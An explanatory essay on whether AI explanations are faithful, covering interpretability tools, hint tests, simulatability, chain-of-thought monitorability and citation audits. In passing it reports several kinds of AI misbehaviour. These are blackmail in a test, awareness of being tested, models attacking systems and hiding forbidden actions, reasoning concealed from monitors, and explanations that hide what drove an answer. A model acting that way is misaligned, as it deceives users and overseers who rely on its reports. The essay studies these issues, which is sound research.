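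Numbers based on the descriptions need similar care. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen points suggested it, so choosing 100 points would probably have given a higher figure. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method found awareness less often than the model openly stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions. The difference between 26% and less than 1% is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test 26% of the time.

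Other tools have different weaknesses. *LatentQA* introduced models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the user seems to be a beginner. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models of this kind, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and the models could base false answers on the question itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", which uses a simple linear calculation to list the words most closely connected with an activation. They present their results as preliminary. A lens has less scope for invention than a language model, but its list of words is a much less complete explanation than a paragraph.

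### What editing an activation establishes

The strongest evidence that a description reflects something real comes from changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 received the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was already planning that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, calculated the difference between the two activations and added it to the model's own activation:

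$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on this model, so the researchers had to exaggerate the difference. This may have pushed the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the objection to unnatural inputs also applies to changes made inside the network.

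Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word more likely whether or not the model was planning anything. The experiment with odd and even numbers is less open to this criticism because the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description without mentioning odd numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had a weaker effect. The description had therefore captured something about the reward that influenced the choice of number.

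A successful intervention shows that the altered part has a causal effect on the output, but not that it is the whole cause. The planned rhyme may be spread over several words or layers, as the researchers suggest, and editing one place may miss the rest. In the refund case, an engineer might find a feature whose removal turns "refundable" into "non-refundable" in 70 out of 100 replies. Something else would be producing the other 30 false promises, and the engineer still wouldn't know why the feature was active.

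A causal effect also isn't a readable reason. "Feature 48,112 was active at the ninth word" may be true and important, but it's no use to the customer. Someone has to translate it into a description such as "the chatbot took your question as a request for reassurance", and that description may be wrong even when the experiment is sound.

### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases monitors of its production models on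 such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use. Two leading teams have thus given lower priority to the complete explanations that a perfect replacement score would require.

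Lindsey's reasons for the change also make the tools more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its written text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator can use an imperfect description as a lead and test it by other means, as the researchers did with the rigged code tool.

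The bank could not do the same with a closed model, because it has no access to the activations. It could alter the chatbot's input, but for anything more it would have to rely on the developer's investigation, which would use tools that the developer does not fully trust.

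## Experiments on the explanations models write

A bank that has no access to its chatbot's activations can still read what the model writes about its own answers, whether in a self-explanation or in the chain of thought before a reply. Anyone who can send the model questions can test these explanations by changing a question and checking whether the stated reasons change to match.

### The hint test

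The hint test measures how often a model's reasoning mentions an influence like the customer's remark, "I assume I'd get it back?" A researcher

1. asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer,
2. asks it again with a hint towards a different option, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C,
3. keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and
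4. counts how many of those have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 100 of 500 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 100. The score is 30%. The other 400 questions don't count because the hint didn't visibly change the answer.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version always put the correct option in the same position in the prompt, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. An explicit hint is a fairer test, because a model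 might respond to such a pattern without being able to report it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, mostly explicit, with questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

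### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

| Kind of hint | What the model reads | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
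| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question give an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option comes first in the list | 186 | Not judged |

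Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the judged cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The low figures for consistency and sycophancy matter most for the bank, because customers often include their own opinions in a question but rarely a stolen answer key.

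Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 39% from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement all contributed. A different classifier would have raised his overall average to 82.6%. A developer could therefore publish either 39% or 75% for a model of the same name, and both could be accurate. The test is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. For example, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used it as one measure to compare language models with compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Compression reduced faithfulness by up to 3.9%.

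Some answers may switch by chance. With the visual pattern, models switched to the hinted option in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If a model changed its answer 9% of the time when asked again, and picked each of the three other options equally often, it would land on the hinted option in 3% of runs even if the hint had no effect. Reasoning that ignored the hint would then be accurate. Young reduced this randomness by having the models choose their most probable next word, but he ran each question only once without a hint. Chance is a much smaller concern for the five hints in words, where models switched in 34% of runs.

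Signs of the hint also appear far less often in replies than in the chains of thought that precede them. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but a reply to a multiple-choice question may contain little more than the answer, and a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, a customer who sees only the reply would learn much less about the hint than an engineer who reads the chain of thought.

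A model could get a perfect score by mentioning every cue it sees, whether or not the cue affected its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) therefore also calculated precision, the share of mentions that came with a switched answer. They tested seven kinds of cue. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged one kind in 59.4% of the cases where it switched, with a precision of 63.0%, and never acknowledged another kind. In roughly a third of its mentions of the first kind, the answer had not switched. Some of those mentions may have been honest, for example if the model considered the cue and rejected it, but readers could not conclude from a mention alone that the cue had decided the answer.

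### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Barez and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They list four requirements for a faithful explanation:

- each step affects the answer (causal relevance),
- the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor (causal dependence),
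- the explanation includes every critical cause (completeness), and
- the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic (soundness).

The soundness requirement is questionable because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge for this reason that soundness isn't strictly necessary, but they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary.

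A model's explanation can fail in different ways. In an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, a model solved a trigonometry problem after reading the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but tracing its internal features showed that it had worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using features that resemble a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Readers can see a third kind of failure without special tools, as when a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction.

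To measure how much researchers rely on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues also collected 1,000 recent papers on it, the latest from June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37). The samples for these two fields are small and the data is now somewhat old, but the results suggest that the problem affects systems people intend to use.

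In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful. A network performs many computations at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so they think the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. Then they looked for evidence that the same reasoning had still mattered.

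One experiment replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The text had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint. In a later run on larger models, the share of changed answers reached 72%.

Another experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

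$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With a professor's opinion as the hint, faithful@$k$ reached almost 0.9 at $k=16$ for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the measure rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint in even a few responses. If 10 of 100 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, yet a customer, who gets only one response, still has a 90% chance of getting one that leaves the hint out.

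Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck would make the score rise similarly for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models the score stayed nearly flat for metadata and visual markers. But luck could also produce this pattern if some kinds of hint appear in responses less often than others to begin with. The score for a hint that appears in 13% of responses would reach about 0.9 by the sixteenth attempt, while the score for one that appears in 0.1% would still be below 0.02.

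Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model writes in response. Averaging over questions gives

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

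Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present gives 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. In that case, the model used that reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly above zero in all three small models. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

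This is good evidence that the reasoning often influences the answer. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. If the professor's opinion led the model to write a one-sided argument for C, that argument would also influence the answer, even if it never mentioned the opinion. The results also depend on an automatic judge that found only 31% of the real mentions of a hint, although the findings held when Zaman and Srivastava excluded every response containing words from the hint.

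In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They require a chain of thought to record only the critical causes, not every computation. Unless the switch happened by chance, the model would have given a different answer without the hint, so the hint is hard to dismiss as a minor detail. The reasoning of Chen and colleagues' models tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't convincingly explain the omission. Still, an omission doesn't make the other stated reasons false. If the bank's chatbot cites section 4 and doesn't mention the customer's assumption, section 4 may also have influenced its answer. A low score on the hint test is therefore a good reason not to treat a model's reasoning as a full list of influences, but it is little evidence of whether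 the listed ones are real.

### Predicting the next answer

The hint test works only on models that hints can sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this susceptibility disappears as models improve, leaving too few cases to measure. They quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning. The open-weight models Young tested still switched answers at average rates of 20% to 45%, but a developer whose model ignored every hint would have no score to report.

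Mayne and colleagues measure simulatability instead, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a related input. They used yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. One question describes a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and asks whether he has heart disease. The test then has five steps:

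1. The model under test answers and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses what the first model will say about the new patient.
4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both guesses.

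Because the second patient is a real case from the dataset, the test avoids the broken sentences that deleting words can produce. The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain,

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. Suppose the predictor is right about 80 of 100 patients without explanations and 87 with them. It has gained 7 of a possible 20, so the NSG is 35%. A rise from 90 to 93.5 would give the same score. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

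Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models consistently did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

An explanation might help just because it gives the predictor a sensible reason for the answer, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the average NSGs for the top three models in each family:

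| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage is small, since an outsider's explanation provides about 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of an NSG of 35% therefore reflects what any capable model could guess from the question and answer. Those guesses may be correct, because different models may judge patients by similar criteria, but a high NSG alone is not evidence that a model can report how it decides.

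The average also hides explanations that mislead readers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the recent proprietary models they list, and in 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

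A model that answers the same question differently each time can't be perfectly predictable, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues asked questions repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall. NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

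NSG measures something a user might want from an explanation, but an explanation can help predict a model's replies without giving their cause. "I usually say that transfer fees are refundable" would predict the next reply well, but the bank could not use it to decide whether to correct a help page or change the model. Mayne and colleagues also describe the extension from yes-or-no answers to free text, which the bank's chatbot writes, as an open problem.

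### Legibility and coverage

A chain of thought can be useful to a human overseer even if it omits some influences, provided it contains the reasoning that matters and the overseer can follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on each of two properties, legibility and coverage. A chain of thought is legible if the person who asked the question can follow it, which requires it to be in the same language as the question. Coverage measures whether it contains all the steps that person would need to reach the model's answer.

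An automatic rater, a language model with written instructions, assigns both scores. Its instructions include examples for a simple problem, finding the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The final answer in each example is 5.

| Reasoning before the answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German to an English question | 0 | 4 |
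| Shows the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only notes that it must calculate $\sqrt{25}$ | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Shows every step, then rejects the result for a made-up law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks although its reasoning ends with 2.92 and the model answered 5. Emmons and colleagues accept this because an overseer could still find the necessary steps in the text. But the text would be a very poor explanation of why the model answered 5.

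The researchers tuned the rater's instructions on versions of a chemistry solution that they had damaged by hand, until its scores matched their expectations. They then automatically damaged a larger set of real reasoning texts, for instance by encoding them or removing an important step, and the scores fell as intended. These checks show that the rater detects severe, artificial damage, but not how well it would detect subtler gaps in ordinary use.

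Emmons and colleagues ran the test on five models, using difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. The rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only responses with correct answers, so that a confused attempt at an impossible problem wouldn't count against a model. All five models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, the test can hardly rank the models. Emmons and colleagues intend it mainly as a warning if a later model does worse. They advise developers not to train models on the scores, because a model could then learn to score well without becoming easier to oversee.

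DeepSeek-R1 scored 98% for coverage, although it had acknowledged only 39% of Chen and colleagues' hints. Both results can be right because the rater checks whether the written steps are sufficient for the answer and has no evidence of which steps the model used. A model that recalled an answer from its training data and then wrote out a textbook proof would get full marks. Emmons and colleagues state that they are not measuring faithfulness.

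There is reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be connected to its answer on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps are part of how it reached the answer. This argument doesn't apply to the customer's question about a fee, which a current model could answer without written reasoning. It also weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out steps, as Anthropic has reported of Claude Mythos 5.2.

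OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that the finding comes largely from adversarial tests, so it may be less informative about everyday use. The disclosure is still valuable because a drop between two models on the same test is easier to interpret than a single high score.

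### The case against existing faithfulness tests

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. According to the paper, the tests that alter an input rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and language models violate all three.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so one run is weak evidence. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But an edit no reader would notice, such as removing a comma, can change a language model's answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. But a language model may ignore the input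 and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion.

Better experiments can address the first two problems. The bank could repeat its question many times and compare how often the customer's assumption changes the answer with how often moving a comma does. If both changed it equally often, the assumption would deserve no special mention in the explanation. The third problem is serious for tests that delete words, because an unchanged answer may mean that the model fell back on its training. It affects the hint test less, because an answer that changes when a hint is added shows that the model used the input.

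The paper also gives reasons to doubt that self-explanations can be faithful in principle. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached the answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage of 2 to 4 points for models explaining themselves, which counts against the strongest version of this view but is too small to refute the general doubt.

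The paper recommends also judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. Faithfulness tests are still needed. The paper maintains that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, at least when the action, such as rewriting section 4, depends on what caused the answer.

Other actions don't depend on what caused the chatbot's answer. The paper suggests treating self-explanations as arguments that a person can examine. An employee can easily check the chatbot's claim that section 4 allows refunds by opening the policy. The employee will find that the fee is never refundable and can correct the answer before another customer loses 30 euros, even if the chatbot never used section 4 to produce it.

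## Scoring whether an answer can be traced to its sources

The employee could check the chatbot's claim quickly because the chatbot had named its source document. Many deployed assistants routinely search for relevant pages, write an answer and attach links to individual sentences. Most published scores for these links measure whether the linked pages support the answer, and very few measure whether the pages influenced it.

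### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Every statement about the outside world counts towards recall, even an obvious one, but questions to the user and remarks about the chatbot itself do not.

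Suppose the bank's chatbot had answered the customer in four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page says | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international transfer costs 30 euros. | Price list | The fee is 30 euros | Yes |
| You can cancel online or by phone. | Help pages A and B | A covers online, B covers phone | Yes, by both together |
| The fee is refundable within 14 days. | Fee policy | The fee is never refundable | No |
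| Refunds arrive within three working days. | None | | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Help pages A and B each support only half of the second sentence, but Liu and colleagues count partial citations like these if the pages together cover the whole sentence and neither does so alone. Three of the four citations therefore count, and precision is 75%. The usual way to combine the two is the harmonic mean:

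$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.50}{0.75 + 0.50} = 0.60.$$

These invented figures are close to what Liu and colleagues found for four search chatbots in early 2023, when recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%.

The bank could improve both scores without helping the customer. If the chatbot dropped the link from its third sentence, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the customer would lose the only link that shows the promise is false. If the chatbot instead replaced that link with one to an out-of-date help page that allowed refunds, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 100%, but she would still lose 30 euros.

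### Who decides whether a page supports a sentence

Liu and colleagues had people judge whether a reader would accept each sentence if it began "According to the cited pages". Human judging is too slow for large audits, so most later studies use a model as the judge. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) needed about 80,000 such judgements and used GPT-5 to make them. On a sample of 100, GPT-5's judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement.

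The judge's errors can noticeably change the result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used a small open-source classifier to check health answers. Its labels matched people's on 81 of 100 statements, a kappa of 0.61, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.78 for the FMTI's human scorers. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people thought the page supported the statement, but the classifier labeled it unsupported. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%.

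Pages that will not load are another problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the linked pages and left them out. Counting a paywalled article as a failure is too harsh if the article does support its sentence, although a reader without a subscription couldn't check it either.

### Audits of deployed assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In 31%, they found a significant sourcing problem, such as a claim that the cited page did not support or an answer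 with no sources.

Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the other three average about 18%. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no direct link to any source. It also often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. An answer on the Los Angeles fires repeatedly cited CBC News, but none of its five links led to its site.

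The EBU notes that the wording of the questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU wants AI companies to link more prominently to its members' work. The journalists gave each answer one overall sourcing grade, so nobody can convert the 31% into recall or precision.

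The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study, and it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Forum AI ran the closest newer test of news answers, asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure combines three faults, so it can't show whether sourcing has improved.

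Two 2026 audits do measure support directly, both for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. They reach very different figures:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 detailed health questions |
| Period | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| What they checked | 98,020 single claims | 12,175 cited statements |
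| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% (corrected) |

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the retrievable text of the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims and did not address another 7.0%.

Part of the gap between the audits may come from counting different units. A sentence can contain several claims, and one unsupported claim fails the whole sentence. If a sentence contains three independent claims, each with an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all three are supported is only $0.89^3 \approx 0.70$. The health questions were also longer and harder than typical searches, and the audits used different judges. A company could therefore advertise 89% support and a critic could report 57% without either being wrong.

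Precision also doesn't measure how many claims lack citations. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no sources at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%), where readers have more reason to check, than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Support is also weak evidence that an answer is true. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements. A cited page can be wrong, and an answer can state a correct fact that its cited page omits. Errors by the two automatic judges would weaken any correlation, though, so a modest link may still exist. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages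 as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but some answers probably do cite AI-generated text.

Deep research tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have similar problems. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems they tested. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher figures from another test, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also notes that tests of whether a source supports a claim usually don't check whether the cited URL exists.

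### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization: the model answers from memory and then attaches a page that fits. The refund promise could have come about in any of these ways:

| | The page influenced the sentence | The page had no influence |
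|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the sentence** | An old help page allows refunds, and the model relied on it | The model answered from memory, then found an old page that agreed |
| **The page does not support it** | The model read "never refundable" and lost the "never" | The model answered from memory and attached the fee policy because it mentions refunds |

The customer can open the page to find out which row an answer is in, but she can't tell which column. The bank needs to know the column because deleting the old help page would fix the fault in the top-left cell but not the one in the top-right cell.

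Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited page and the page both supports the statement and causally affected it. Only the top-left case meets this definition. The ordinary meaning of faithfulness doesn't require the page to support the statement, so it would also include a citation to the misread policy.

To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded which passages it cited. Then they took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase carried no information by itself, so a citation to that passage suggested that the model was matching words.

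The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of its new answers. When it did, it cited the passage ending in that phrase 12% of the time (116 of 936) if the passage was random, 57% if the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if it had previously cited the passage for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is more than the experiment can show. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage planted to attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The altered passage may also have influenced the second answer, since it was on the right topic and contained the right words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require examining the model's internal states, and that testing only one model limits their conclusions. The experiment does show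 that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, so a correct link should not be taken as evidence that the passage shaped the answer.

Their definition also suggests a more direct test. Instead of removing the help page, an evaluator could change the relevant fact on it and see whether the answer changes. If the bank replaced "14 days" with "10 days" and the replies changed to match, the citation would be faithful for the deadline, though not necessarily for the promise of a refund.

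### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers without retrieving documents, its sources are somewhere in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches that data for the exact words of the model's answer. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

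The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It can do this in seconds because an index has already sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Many of these matches are commonplace, so the tool estimates how unusual each one is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

$$P(\text{stretch}) = \prod_i p(t_i).$$

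Long stretches with rare words have the lowest values, and the tool keeps these first. The number it keeps is limited to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so it keeps up to 23 stretches for an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' trial. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

Suppose the tool found "the fee is refundable within 14 days" on a travel agency's website. The model might have learned the phrase there or from one of many other sites. It might also have combined a general pattern about refunds with a common deadline, or copied the words from a help page it had just retrieved through search. The tool would show the same match in every case. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence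 for it.

Showing that a document caused an answer would require retraining the model without that document, which is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Influence functions estimate a training example's effect mathematically, but they also require too much computation for a training set of trillions of tokens.

Researchers can at least test whether a tracing tool finds a text's known source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) did this with code whose variables had been renamed, for example from "total = price + fee" to "x = a + b". The score was mean reciprocal rank, which averages $1/r$ over all searches, where $r$ is the position of the true source in the results. A search scores 1 if the true source is first and 0.25 if it is fourth.

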